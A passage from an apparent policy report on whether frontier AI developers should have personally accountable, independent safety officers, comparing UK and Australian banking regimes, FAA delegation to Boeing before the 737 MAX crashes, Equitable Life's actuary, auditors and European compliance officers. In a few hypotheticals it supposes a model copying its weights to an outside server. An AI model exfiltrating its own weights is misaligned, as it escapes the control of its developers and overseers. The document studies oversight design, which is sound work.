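The regulators' own evaluations are favourable. The PRA published one in December 2020, based largely on surveys and interviews, in which most firms thought the regime had improved behaviour. When the regulators asked for views again in 2023, the FCA found "broad agreement that the regime is effective". The firms' praise is somewhat credible because they also complained freely about the paperwork, but managers may be reluctant to say the rules do not work when the regulator can punish them. Neither exercise compared similar firms with and without the regime, so nobody knows how many failures it has prevented.

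### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Britain is now reducing the regime's burden on firms while keeping its central idea. The government and regulators began consulting on changes in July 2025, aiming to halve that burden. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), which responds to the consultation, concludes that several legal requirements do not improve governance or conduct.

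Many of the complaints were about certification, the part of the regime that covers less senior staff whose work could seriously harm customers or the firm. Firms must confirm every year that each of these people is fit and proper, which can mean thousands of assessments at a single firm. Several respondents said the certificate had become a formality.

On 22 October 2026, the regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*, 2026). The FCA estimates that its proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what the regime costs them. For some senior roles, firms could also vet candidates themselves and notify the regulators instead of waiting for approval.

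The FCA acknowledged that less oversight could increase risk. Lawyers also warned that company-led notification could let in "bad apples", according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. The changes depend on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which the government introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026, according to HFW. Parliament had not yet passed the bill when the regulators published their proposals. The FCA hopes to introduce the changes in the second half of 2027.

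The high cost of certification is a poor guide to what a regime for AI safety officers would cost. If the law covered three senior people at each of five frontier developers, the regulator would have 15 people to assess, not 139,000. The move away from prior approval is more relevant. If British regulators believe, after ten years, that they can do without approving some senior bankers in advance, a new AI regulator might reasonably start by requiring developers only to notify it of appointments.

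Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has covered banks since March 2024, and insurers and pension funds since March 2025. Firms register their senior executives with the regulators, who do not approve each one beforehand. The executives must deal openly with the regulators and take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches. They cannot be fined just for failing in these duties, but the regulators can disqualify them and the firm must cut their bonuses. To make those cuts possible, firms generally have to hold back at least 40% of an executive's variable pay for four years. Cutting deferred pay could be a powerful sanction at AI companies, where senior staff often receive much of their pay in shares.

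### Scapegoats, recruits and supervisors

Supporters of a similar regime for AI companies say it would stop committees from diluting individual responsibility. This is a good argument at companies like Google DeepMind and OpenAI, where councils and advisory groups share the work of judging risks. Most of the benefit would come before anything went wrong. An officer personally accountable for the quality of safety testing would have a strong reason to demand enough staff and full access to the results, and executives would find it awkward to refuse in writing.

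Critics reply that naming one person makes it easier to blame that person for everyone else's decisions. A chief executive could give the safety officer little power, ignore their advice and, after a disaster, use the officer's statement of responsibilities to blame them.

The TSB case gives this objection some support. Abarca was the only person the PRA fined over the failure, although the whole board was responsible for the bank and he had already helped to delay the move once. But he had also given his colleagues an assurance without telling them how weak its basis was, so he was partly at fault. Regulators have also fined the chief executives of Barclays and Wyelands, so they do not only punish people lower down. The danger of scapegoating is greatest when an officer has responsibility without authority. A regulator could look for this in advance and reject any statement that made an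 officer responsible for releases they had no power to stop.

Personal accountability may deter candidates. Several firms told HM Treasury that it put off people from abroad, particularly Americans. But the firms had an interest in lighter regulation, and they also blamed slow approvals and Britain's rules on deferring bonuses, so the effect of accountability alone is unclear. AI developers would probably find recruitment harder than banks do, because few people can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, and most of them could instead take a well-paid research job with no personal liability.

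The effect on recruitment would depend on the penalty. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, it offered $555,000 a year plus equity. A fine of 15% of that salary, the rate the PRA used for Abarca, would be about $83,000, which would be unpleasant but not ruinous, and the rules could allow the company to pay the officer's legal costs. The risk of a prison sentence or a lifetime ban would deter many more people. A legal duty might also attract some candidates, especially those who would refuse the job today because they expect executives to ignore them.

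The regime also assumes an experienced supervisor, and this objection is harder to answer. "Reasonable steps" has a usable meaning in banking because supervisors have watched many banks manage many large computer projects. There are only a few frontier developers, and their methods change quickly. Even the FCA finds it hard to say what it expects of managers on AI. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complained that its recent findings on good practice in financial firms' use of AI did little to clarify this.

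An AI regulator could begin with things that are easy to check, such as whether the officer read the full test results, reported the caveats and recorded any disagreement among staff. Abarca's main failures were of this kind. The regulator could spot similar failures by a safety officer without being better than the developer at evaluating models.

Approving the officers in advance would be harder, because there are no agreed qualifications for the job. It would also give the government a veto over who judges the models, which it could use to block a candidate it considered too strict.

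### The chief executive or the safety officer?

Some advocates of personal liability focus more on the people above the safety officer. In an October opinion article for Fortune, Giorgos Tsetis (2026) called for AI executives to face personal legal consequences when they knowingly put the public at risk. Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair growth supplements, and invests in AI companies including Anthropic and xAI. Personal liability could cost those companies money, but he argues it would also earn them public trust.

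Tsetis writes that his own legal responsibility for Nutrafol's products kept him awake at night and made him worry about dangers that were not on any checklist. This is one founder's experience in a very different industry, so it is weak evidence about how AI executives would behave. He would punish executives who release systems they know to be seriously risky, underfund their safety teams, ignore those teams' warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public, but he would not punish them for every failure. He does not say whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

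A safety officer lacks the power to engage in most of this conduct. The officer may not control the safety budget or the release decision, and is unlikely to ignore their own warnings.

American food law links personal liability to authority in a similar way. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, after inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse. He was held liable, and fined $250, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the infestation, even though he had not caused it.

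By the same reasoning, the duty to take reasonable steps before releasing a model should fall on the chief executive. A law that punished only the safety officer would leave out the person with the most power and often the most to gain from a release.

The chief executive is a worse choice than the safety officer for the duty of openness. A chief executive may never hear about a strange test result, and has a stronger motive than anyone to believe it is harmless. If only the chief executive had to inform the regulator, staff could protect the chief executive by withholding bad news. The safety officer is likely to know more and would usually lose less by reporting a problem.

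In British banks, the chief executive and the chief risk officer each have their own statement of responsibilities, and both must follow Conduct Rule 4. An AI law could likewise make the chief executive answer for release decisions and for funding safety work, make the safety officer answer for the quality of the risk assessment, and require both to be open with the regulator. If the chief executive overruled the officer and the model then caused serious harm, the regulator would know to examine the chief executive's decision first, and the chief executive would find it much harder to blame the officer than if the officer had approved the release. If the officer had approved it, the chief executive's lawyers would probably argue that relying on the officer's advice was itself a reasonable step.

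## Can someone paid by the company act for the regulator?

Boeing employees approve much of the design of Boeing's aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. British life insurers each used to employ an actuary, and the government expected the actuary to warn it if the insurer was in trouble. American companies pay their auditors, who must report serious wrongdoing to the government if the company doesn't correct it.

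In all three cases, the regulator relied on someone with a financial reason to please the company. An AI regulator that relied on safety officers would be doing the same. The arrangements had some value even though the company paid these people. They failed worst when the company also controlled who held the job or what information reached the regulator, and the regulator checked too little for itself.

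| Person | Who chose them | Who paid them | What they had to tell the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing representative, before 2022 | Boeing | Boeing | Whether the aircraft met FAA standards |
| British appointed actuary, until 2004 | The insurer | The insurer | Whether the insurer could pay its policyholders |
| American company auditor | The company | The company | Serious illegal acts that the company had not put right |

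### How Boeing employees act for the FAA

US law lets the FAA delegate the work of certifying that aircraft meet safety standards to qualified people outside the agency. The FAA has done this for more than 50 years. It has too few engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, and the manufacturers' engineers usually know the designs better. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report that the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

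Since 2009, Boeing has worked under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets Boeing employees test parts, inspect aircraft and approve designs in the FAA's name. The FAA calls these employees unit members, and used to call them authorised representatives. The FAA's 2024 *Expert Panel Review Report*, by a panel that Congress ordered, explains that a unit member is legally distinct from Boeing when doing this work and must act independently of it. But Boeing still provides the unit member's salary, benefits and supervisor.

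Before 2009, the FAA appointed individual engineers to do this work. Many drew a company salary, but each had a regular contact at the agency. Under the ODA, Boeing chose its own representatives with little FAA involvement, and Boeing managers stood between them and the FAA's specialists. The FAA accepted this partly because it wanted fewer queries. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that the older representatives knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that "that check is no longer there". This is one person's recollection, but the comparison is useful because the source of the pay stayed the same while Boeing gained control over appointments and access to the regulator.

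The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff for 1,500 representatives. Only 24 of them were engineers, so there were more than 60 representatives for each engineer. An international team of aviation regulators found that the office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the work.

The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and to handle anything new or safety-critical itself. In 2013, it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX, a new version of Boeing's best-selling airliner. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

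American airlines had one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights between 2010 and 2018. Defenders of delegation can cite this record, but it is weaker evidence for the ODA than it seems, because the FAA had approved the designs of many of those aircraft under the older system.

### What the FAA did not hear about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some situations. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from this sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on two aircraft. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

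Some of Boeing's representatives had known about serious problems with MCAS. In a simulator, one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that several representatives knew about the test between 2015 and 2018 but did not tell the FAA, because no rule specifically required them to.

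In June 2016, after a test pilot had struggled with repeated MCAS activation in flight, a representative asked whether pilots could cope with it. Boeing reviewed the question, decided there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. Another representative asked how MCAS would behave if the sensor gave false data, and colleagues largely dismissed the concern. Nobody passed either question to the FAA.

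Other representatives went along with decisions that left the FAA less well informed. In 2013, one approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing feared that calling it a "new function" would lead to stricter certification and more pilot training. Boeing later told the committee that the staff involved had agreed to keep using the name MCAS, but the meeting record shows that they agreed to use it internally and describe the software differently outside the company. In 2017, a representative did not tell the FAA that a sensor warning required by the approved design did not work on most of the fleet.

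This is stronger evidence for a duty to report than anything in the AI incidents of 2026. The representatives understood the aircraft, and some asked the right questions years before the crashes. In American nuclear law, information that reasonably indicates a serious defect triggers a duty to report. Under a similar rule, the representatives who knew about the ten-second test would probably have had to report it. The one who asked about repeated activation might not have had to, since colleagues had offered a plausible answer.

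To fulfill such a duty, representatives would also have needed a direct route to the FAA. The international team found that Boeing's procedures allowed them to contact the agency only with technical questions about its documented methods for showing compliance. A representative with a vaguer concern had to take it to a Boeing manager or adviser, who could explain it away.

It is less certain that the FAA would have acted. In March 2016, Boeing redesigned MCAS to make it more powerful and did not tell the FAA office that oversaw its representatives. FAA test pilots in another office knew about the change from flight tests but did not tell that office either. The committee also found that senior FAA managers had sometimes supported Boeing against the agency's own engineers, including over the 737 MAX's rudder cables.

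### The 39% figure

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes the results of Boeing's November 2016 survey of its representatives in two ways. In one passage, it reports that 39% of those who responded "perceived potential" undue pressure, and in others that they had experienced it. People often cite the second version, but the first is more cautious and probably closer to what Boeing asked.

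Just over 520 people took part, about a third of the representatives. Those who had felt pressured may have been more eager to respond, or more afraid to respond. About 200 respondents had felt pressured, which is roughly one in seven of all representatives even if nobody else had. Four-fifths of those 200 had encountered pressure more than once.

The survey also found that 29% of respondents worried about what would happen if they reported undue pressure. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, emphasised to Congress that 97% understood how to report it. An employee may know the procedure and still be afraid to use it. Respondents blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of being both the FAA's representative and Boeing's technical expert.

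The FAA told Boeing in letters in June 2019 and March 2020 that it was investigating possible undue pressure on representatives (Claims Journal, 2020). The FAA could also remove a representative who did the job badly, but it rarely did. In one earlier case the process took more than three years, while a Boeing manager could make a representative's working life worse within a week.

### What Congress changed, and what it left alone

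Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, the FAA has had to approve each new unit member since January 2022, though the aircraft manufacturer still selects the candidates. The agency has 30 days to decide, according to PolicyRisk's *Approval of Organization Designation Authorization Unit Members*. The section of the U.S. Code that requires this approval also allows contractors and suppliers' employees to serve as unit members.

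Congress also made it unlawful for supervisors at airliner manufacturers to interfere with unit members' work. A supervisor who does so can personally face a civil penalty (Justia, *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*, 2020). Interference includes threats, harassment and giving a unit member other duties that conflict with the FAA work (FindLaw, *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*). Unit members must personally and promptly report interference (PolicyRisk, *Interference with the Duties of Organization Designation Authorization Unit Members*), but this duty covers pressure on the unit member, not defects in the aircraft.

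Under the act, neither the FAA nor the manufacturer may stop unit members from talking to FAA staff. The act also requires manufacturers to give the FAA the details of any system that, like MCAS, can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. Congress therefore gave unit members permission to speak but put the duty to disclose on the manufacturer, which still pays them.

The expert panel checked how well this was working at Boeing. It interviewed more than 250 people at the company and the FAA and read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. It found that Boeing had made interference harder by moving management of the ODA unit away from the business units and design engineers. But managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings, which affect who loses work in a downturn. Some unit members said their assignments had changed without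 their asking after they raised concerns.

Some engineers had new supervisors on paper but still reported to their old ones. The manager who influenced an engineer's pay and career could also take part in the annual audit of that engineer's work for the FAA. The interviews show that Boeing could meet an independence rule on its organisation chart without changing much about an engineer's daily work. Interviews like these cannot establish how common retaliation was, and Boeing's lawyers had briefed some employees before they were interviewed.

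The panel also found problems at the FAA. FAA staff described cases in which their managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit members and the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either group. A Boeing engineer gains little by siding with the FAA if FAA managers then defer to the company.

One recommendation seems to conflict with the lesson of the 737 MAX. The panel told the FAA not to press unit members for information outside their authorised functions. FAA staff had been asking them about suppliers, quality control and safety problems on aircraft already in service, which the panel thought were matters for Boeing or the FAA itself. The panel had a point, because colleagues may stop talking to an employee who becomes the regulator's general informant. However, a strict boundary could encourage the attitude that kept the ten-second test from the FAA. A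 rule could require unit members to volunteer evidence of serious danger, whatever its subject, while protecting them from routine questions about matters outside their authorised functions.

The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). Boeing's culture was slower to change. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) reported that in a May 2024 survey of Boeing employees, only 47% agreed that schedule pressure did not make their team lower its standards. Most Boeing employees are not unit members, but unit members work alongside them.

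In May 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. That September, it proposed fining the company $3.1 million for safety violations in late 2023 and early 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, although the member had decided that it did not meet the standards. The case shows that the pressure continued after the 2020 act, but also that a unit member could reach an unwelcome conclusion and that the FAA could find out about the pressure.

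Later that month, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some individual aircraft. The FAA had taken back that power for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Boeing and the FAA would now issue the certificates in alternate weeks. This is a sensible way to delegate, because FAA inspectors keep doing the work themselves and can compare their findings with those of Boeing's staff.

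### One man in two jobs at Equitable Life

Britain's appointed actuaries resembled AI safety officers more closely than Boeing's representatives do, because each insurer relied on one senior person. From the 1970s until the end of 2004, every British life insurer had to appoint an actuary to calculate whether it had enough money to keep promises that might last for decades. The insurer chose and paid the actuary, but under professional guidance, actuaries were expected to go to the government if the board ignored a serious warning. Regulators therefore treated them as a source of early information.

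Equitable Life was a mutual insurer, owned by its more than one million policyholders. It had promised many of them a minimum rate for turning their savings into a pension. These guarantees became expensive when interest rates fell in 1993, and Equitable tried to recover the cost by paying smaller final bonuses to people who used the guarantees. In July 2000, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that it could not do this. Equitable closed to new business that December.

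Roy Ranson became Equitable's appointed actuary in 1982. He became a director in 1985 and chief executive in 1991, according to The Independent's *Penrose report 'deeply flawed', blasts former Equitable chief*. He was both appointed actuary and chief executive until 1997, so he was responsible for warning the government about his own decisions.

The government asked Lord Penrose, a Scottish judge, to investigate. According to a Treasury minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 2004), Penrose found that Ranson had not kept the board fully informed about the company's finances, although the appointed actuary had a clear responsibility to do so. Penrose also described a culture of "manipulation" and "concealment" among some former senior managers.

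The dual role also removed a way for staff to raise concerns inside the company. In late 1993, a staff actuary named Andrew Soundy learned how Equitable planned to deal with the guarantees. According to the Penrose report, he approached Ranson, who was both chief executive and actuary. If two people had held those posts, Soundy could have gone to an actuary who had not made the plan and who had a professional duty to tell the regulators if the company's finances were in danger.

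Regulators could have prevented this, but in June 1991 they approved Ranson as chief executive without insisting that he give up the actuary's job, and over the next six years they never considered using their powers to remove him from the dual role, according to Insurance Regulation & Accounting's *Findings of fact*. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government bodies, concluded that this had neutralised the actuary as a "whistle-blower". She called the regulators "passive, reactive, and complacent".

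The Treasury minister put most of the blame on the company, which suited a government facing demands for compensation. The ombudsman put more of it on the regulators. The accounts are compatible, since the regulators had relied on Ranson to give a warning that only he could give, and had not noticed that he had little reason to give it.

Separating the jobs might not have saved Equitable. The company did separate them when Ranson left in 1997, and it still closed three years later, although the guarantees were many years old by then. Ranson also faced little personal risk afterwards. Accountancy Age's *Former Equitable CEO escapes action* reported that a watchdog declined to investigate him because he was 73, retired and unlikely to work in finance again.

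The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, abolished the role of appointed actuary at the end of 2004. It wanted directors, not the actuary, to take responsibility for valuing an insurer's promises to policyholders, and it made the valuation part of the outside audit. Insurers still needed an actuary to advise the board, but that person could not also be the chairman or chief executive. Actuaries kept their legal duty to report serious problems to the regulator, but they were no longer also responsible for the valuation.

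An AI law could easily copy the ban on combining jobs. It would be simple to stop a chief executive from also being the safety officer, but harder to decide whether the ban should also cover a chief science officer, such as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan.

### When auditors must report

Outside auditors are more independent than actuaries or Boeing's representatives because they work for a separate firm with other clients. But an auditor who reports a client can still expect to lose that client, so lawmakers have had to decide whether to require auditors to report or only permit it.

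Britain gave bank auditors a duty to report to regulators after the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which had used fraud to hide enormous losses. Regulators closed it in July 1991. At the time, the law allowed a bank's auditors to pass information to the Bank of England without breaching confidentiality, but did not require them to. An inquiry by Lord Justice Bingham recommended making this a duty, and the government did so in 1994. A bank's auditor must now tell the regulators if it reasonably believes that the bank has, or may have, committed a breach that matters significantly to them.

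American auditors have a narrower duty under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995. The GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, sets out how it works:

1. An auditor who discovers a possible illegal act tells the company's management and makes sure that the board or its audit committee knows.
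2. The auditor reports formally to the board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, senior management has not dealt with it properly, and the auditor expects to depart from a standard audit report or resign as a result.
3. The board has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and must send the auditor a copy of what it sent.
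4. If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC.

The company gets a chance to correct the problem and then to report it. If it does neither, the SEC should receive the auditor's report about two business days after the board does. These reports are confidential, and investors cannot sue an auditor over what it writes in them. A similar procedure would suit AI well, because a safety officer could give the developer a day to report stolen weights and then check that it did.

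Auditors have rarely taken the last step. Between the start of 1996 and 15 May 2003, the SEC received only 29 section 10A reports, about four a year. It was handling roughly 140 enforcement cases a year that involved accounting or auditing. John Dingell, the congressman who had asked for the count, called the numbers "abysmal" in a letter published by the House Committee on Energy and Commerce Democrats.

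The accounting profession's more flattering explanation was that companies usually put things right once the auditor told them. If so, the threat of a report was working even when no report was sent. The GAO's *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* (2000) offers a little evidence for this view. The SEC had identified seven cases in which an auditor might have failed to send a report, and in four of them it found no sign of an illegal act that required one. But the SEC could count only the failures it knew about.

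The few reports that arrived were useful. By May 2003, eight of the 29 had led to action against the company, and ten more companies were under investigation. The GAO also counted seven cases that the SEC had brought against auditors for failing to report, most of which ended in suspensions of one to ten years. Auditors report their own clients, much as AI safety officers would report their employers, so these figures are another reason to think the officers would be more likely to stay silent than to file reports in the large numbers that British banks do.

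Auditors also have to find wrongdoing before they can report it. In 2002, internal auditors at the telecoms company WorldCom uncovered billions of dollars of false accounting that Arthur Andersen, its outside auditor, had missed.

After WorldCom and other scandals, Congress required listed companies to have a committee of independent directors hire the auditor and set its fee. The company still pays, but the executives whose accounts are under review no longer choose the auditor. Frontier developers could similarly have independent directors appoint the safety officer and set their salary.

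The SEC also had a good way of checking for missing reports. A listed company had to tell the SEC within five business days if its auditor resigned or was dismissed, and had to disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor. In the 2002 fiscal year, the SEC received about 2,800 of these notices and reviewed them all. If AI developers had to explain each change of safety officer in similar notices, their regulator would have far fewer to read, and a company that replaced an awkward officer would at least attract its attention.

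An experiment in Gujarat, India, provides better evidence about pay and appointment. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported falsely that it was within the legal limit. From 2009, researchers worked with the state regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the pay alone. The experiment still suggests that the FRONTIER Act's arrangement, under which developers would hire their own verification organisations, needs close government checking.

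### What an AI regulator could delegate

The FAA's original principle was to delegate familiar work and keep new or critical work for itself. Applied to AI, that principle would leave little for a safety officer to approve on a regulator's behalf, because every frontier model is new in important respects and there is no agreed standard for how safe one has to be. A Boeing engineer can check a part against a written requirement, but a safety officer who certified for the government that a model was safe to release would partly be deciding what the government's standard was.

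An officer is better suited to some narrower tasks, such as confirming that the developer ran the required tests on the version of the model it plans to release, that the logs are complete, or that the controls protecting the weights are working. An inspector could repeat a sample of these checks, as the FAA does by issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

There would be many more regulators per officer than at Boeing. If five developers each had three such officers, all senior staff, the European AI Office's safety unit would have more than two staff per officer. But a shortage of staff was only part of the FAA's problem. The international team suggested that the FAA's engineers might have lacked the technical insight to assess the 737 MAX because they had been too little involved in the work. An agency that delegates too much can lose the skill it needs to supervise the work, and a new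 AI regulator would start with much less of that skill.

Requiring safety officers to report incidents demands less trust from a regulator than letting them approve models on its behalf. If an officer reports that a model has copied its weights to an outside server, the government can investigate without accepting the officer's opinion about whether the model is safe. But if the officer has already approved the model in the government's name, reporting the copying may also mean admitting that the approval was a mistake. Lawmakers who want officers to report such incidents should therefore be wary of also giving them the power to approve models.

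## Is it better to give the officer independence without a duty to report?

More than 700,000 organisations in Europe have registered a data protection officer. The law protects these officers from their employers but does not require them to tell the regulator when their employer breaks the rules. Lawmakers could give AI safety officers a similar job. The officer would monitor the company's work, advise its leaders and be hard to dismiss, and the company would remain responsible for reporting incidents.

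Supporters of this approach argue that colleagues speak more freely to someone who is not an informant. Critics reply that executives can ignore a protected adviser. As a compromise, one German law requires management to tell the regulator when it rejects the officer's advice.

### The data protection officer

Articles 37 to 39 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) set out the role of the data protection officer. Public bodies must have one, and so must organisations whose main activities involve monitoring people or handling sensitive information, such as health records, on a large scale. The officer can be an employee or an outside contractor.

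Under Article 38, the organisation must involve the officer in all data protection issues and provide enough resources for the job. It must not give the officer instructions on how to do it, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

Article 39 lists the officer's tasks, including advising the organisation, monitoring whether it obeys the law, cooperating with the data protection authority and acting as the authority's contact point. The list does not include reporting the organisation's breaches to the authority.

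Suppose the data protection officer at a private hospital discovers that it is selling patients' records to an advertiser. The officer must tell the hospital that this is illegal, and can take the matter to the chief executive. If the chief executive refuses to stop, the officer may consult the data protection authority "where appropriate" and should cooperate if it investigates. But the GDPR does not require the officer to report the sales to the authority. If hackers stole the records instead, the hospital would normally have to notify the authority within 72 hours. That duty falls on the hospital rather than the officer, just as the duties in American frontier AI laws fall on companies.

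The officer must also keep secrets learned in the job, as national or EU law requires. Official guidance says officers can still seek the authority's advice. It is less clear how far they can go in volunteering evidence against their employer, so the GDPR gives them a weaker permission to report than a whistleblower law would.

### Two rulings on independence

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled on how far a country can protect these officers and when an officer is too compromised to keep the post.

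The first dispute, the CJEU's *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), concerned a woman who became head of legal affairs at a German company in January 2018 and its data protection officer two weeks later. In July the company gave her notice, saying it was outsourcing both functions. The GDPR forbids dismissing an officer for doing the job, but not for other reasons such as a genuine reorganisation. German law went further, allowing dismissal only for "just cause", meaning something serious enough to end the contract without notice.

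The court held that countries may add this protection, as long as employers can still dismiss officers who are unqualified or fail to do the job properly. Germany's Federal Labour Court then rejected the company's appeal. Under the GDPR alone, she would probably have had to show that the reorganisation was a pretext. AI companies reorganise often, so this difference would matter a lot to a safety officer.

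In the CJEU's *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), a company's data protection officer also chaired its works council, the elected body that represents employees. The company removed him as data protection officer in December 2017 at the request of the state data protection authority. The CJEU ruled that a conflict of interest may exist if an officer's other work leads them to determine "the objectives and methods of processing personal data", and that national courts must decide this case by case. It added that laws protecting officers must not keep someone in the post who has lost their independence through such a conflict. Germany's Federal Labour Court later decided that the two roles were normally incompatible, which justified the removal.

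By a similar test, a chief science officer who helps choose how a company trains its models could not also be its independent safety officer. Anthropic's arrangement might fail for another reason, since its Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final decision on deployment with the chief executive. A power to block releases seems compatible with independence, because the officer would still be reviewing other people's plans, but sharing responsibility for the decision to release is harder to reconcile with that independence.

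Germany may soon protect fewer data protection officers. In December 2025, the chancellor and the leaders of the German states agreed to abolish the national rule that makes many private companies appoint one, leaving only the GDPR's narrower requirement. German law gives special protection from dismissal only to officers whose appointment is compulsory, so officers whom companies kept voluntarily would probably lose it. BvD, an association of data protection officers with an obvious interest in keeping the rule, objected in *Die Rolle der Datenschutzbeauftragten (DSB) stärken* (2025) that companies would have the same legal duties but would need to pay for more legal advice.

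### When a disagreement reaches the authority

German law has long required factories, waste companies and users of radioactive material to appoint their own officers. The rules on dismissing these officers are much the same. The main difference is what happens when an officer and management disagree.

Germany's Federal Immission Control Act requires large industrial plants to have an emissions officer. The operator must get this officer's opinion before deciding on investments or new processes that could affect emissions. The opinion must reach whoever makes the decision early enough to influence it. An officer who cannot agree with the plant manager on an important matter can take it to top management, which must give the officer full reasons if it also rejects the proposal.

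The disagreement then ends inside the company. The officer's annual report also goes only to the operator. But the authority learns when the operator appoints or removes an officer, and can demand the replacement of an officer who is unreliable or lacks expertise. Waste officers have the same right to address management, according to the Bayerisches Landesamt für Umwelt's *Betriebsbeauftragte* (2022).

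Plants where an accident could endanger the public may need a separate major-accident officer. This officer must immediately tell the operator about dangerous malfunctions and keep a written record of the steps taken for at least five years. The officer does not have to send the record to the authority, but an inspector investigating an accident would know that it should exist.

Radiation protection is different. The Radiation Protection Act, in an English translation from BMUV, the federal environment ministry, sets out a procedure for disagreements in section 71:

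1. The officer tells management without undue delay about any deficiency that harms radiation protection, and proposes a way to correct it.
2. If they cannot agree, management must reject the proposal in writing and give its reasons.
3. Management must send copies of the rejection to the authority and to the works council or staff committee.
4. If management does not write the rejection or does not send it to the authority, the officer may contact the authority directly.

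The authority therefore hears about a disagreement when management formally rejects a proposed remedy. The company must report it, and the officer may, but need not, report it if the company fails to. The officer also has duties under the act to ensure compliance with the rules, within the powers that management has assigned in writing, and to help avert any danger to people or the environment. The authority receives a list of those powers and can block the appointment of someone who has too few.

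Suppose a model copies part of its weights to an outside server and the safety officer proposes stopping all tests until the company understands why. Under the emissions rule, the chief executive could refuse, say the cause was probably a software fault, and tell nobody else. Under the radiation rule, the chief executive would have to send the regulator that explanation in writing, and many executives would find it easier to stop the tests for a few days.

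However, such a rule applies only after someone makes a formal proposal. If the Boeing representatives who worried about MCAS had proposed a change and Boeing had refused it, the FAA would have been notified of the refusal. Asking questions alone would not have triggered the rule.

### Platforms, Chinese data and arms exports

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to have compliance officers who are independent of the company's operations. The head of compliance must be a senior manager and can warn the board directly about legal breaches or serious risks. The company cannot remove this person without the board's approval. The officers must ensure that the company properly identifies and reduces risks, such as the spread of illegal content, and must cooperate with regulators. But the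 act does not require them to report the company on their own initiative. AI safety officers could fill this role fairly easily, because it already combines technical risk assessment with advice to the board.

China goes further in one respect, by letting the officer report directly to the authorities. Its Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since 1 January 2025, cover companies that handle "important data", meaning data whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy or public health. Article 30 requires each company to name a network data security officer who belongs to its management and has relevant expertise. The officer "has the right" to report on the security of the company's data but no duty to do so, and the article does not protect the officer from dismissal for reporting. Companies that hold certain kinds of important data must also vet the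 officer's background, and can ask the police or state security agencies to help. An officer vetted this way might feel answerable to the state even though the regulations make reporting optional.

American arms exporters need an "empowered official" to sign their applications for export licences. The State Department's rules require this person to be an employee with some authority over policy or management. The official must be able to investigate any aspect of a proposed export, check that it is legal, and refuse to sign "without prejudice or other adverse recourse". A company that wants the licence therefore has to satisfy the official or find another who will sign. It could appoint several officials, which would weaken the protection.

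An AI law could adopt this rule by requiring an independent officer's signature before a release. Most officers who advise the company can only object, but this one could hold up the release without reporting to the regulator. The export rules do contain one duty to report. Anyone, including an empowered official, who knows of a sale or transfer of controlled arms to certain prohibited countries, such as China and Iran, must inform the State Department immediately.

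| Officer | What happens if management rejects their advice | Must the officer report it to the government? |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection officer | The officer can go to top management and consult the authority | No |
| German emissions officer | Top management must explain its reasons to the officer | No |
| German radiation protection officer | Management must send its written reasons to the authority | No, but the officer may if management does not |
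| EU platform compliance head | The officer can warn the board | No |
| Chinese data security officer | The officer can report to the authorities | No |
| US empowered official | The officer can refuse to sign | Only for certain prohibited countries |

### Would colleagues tell the officer more?

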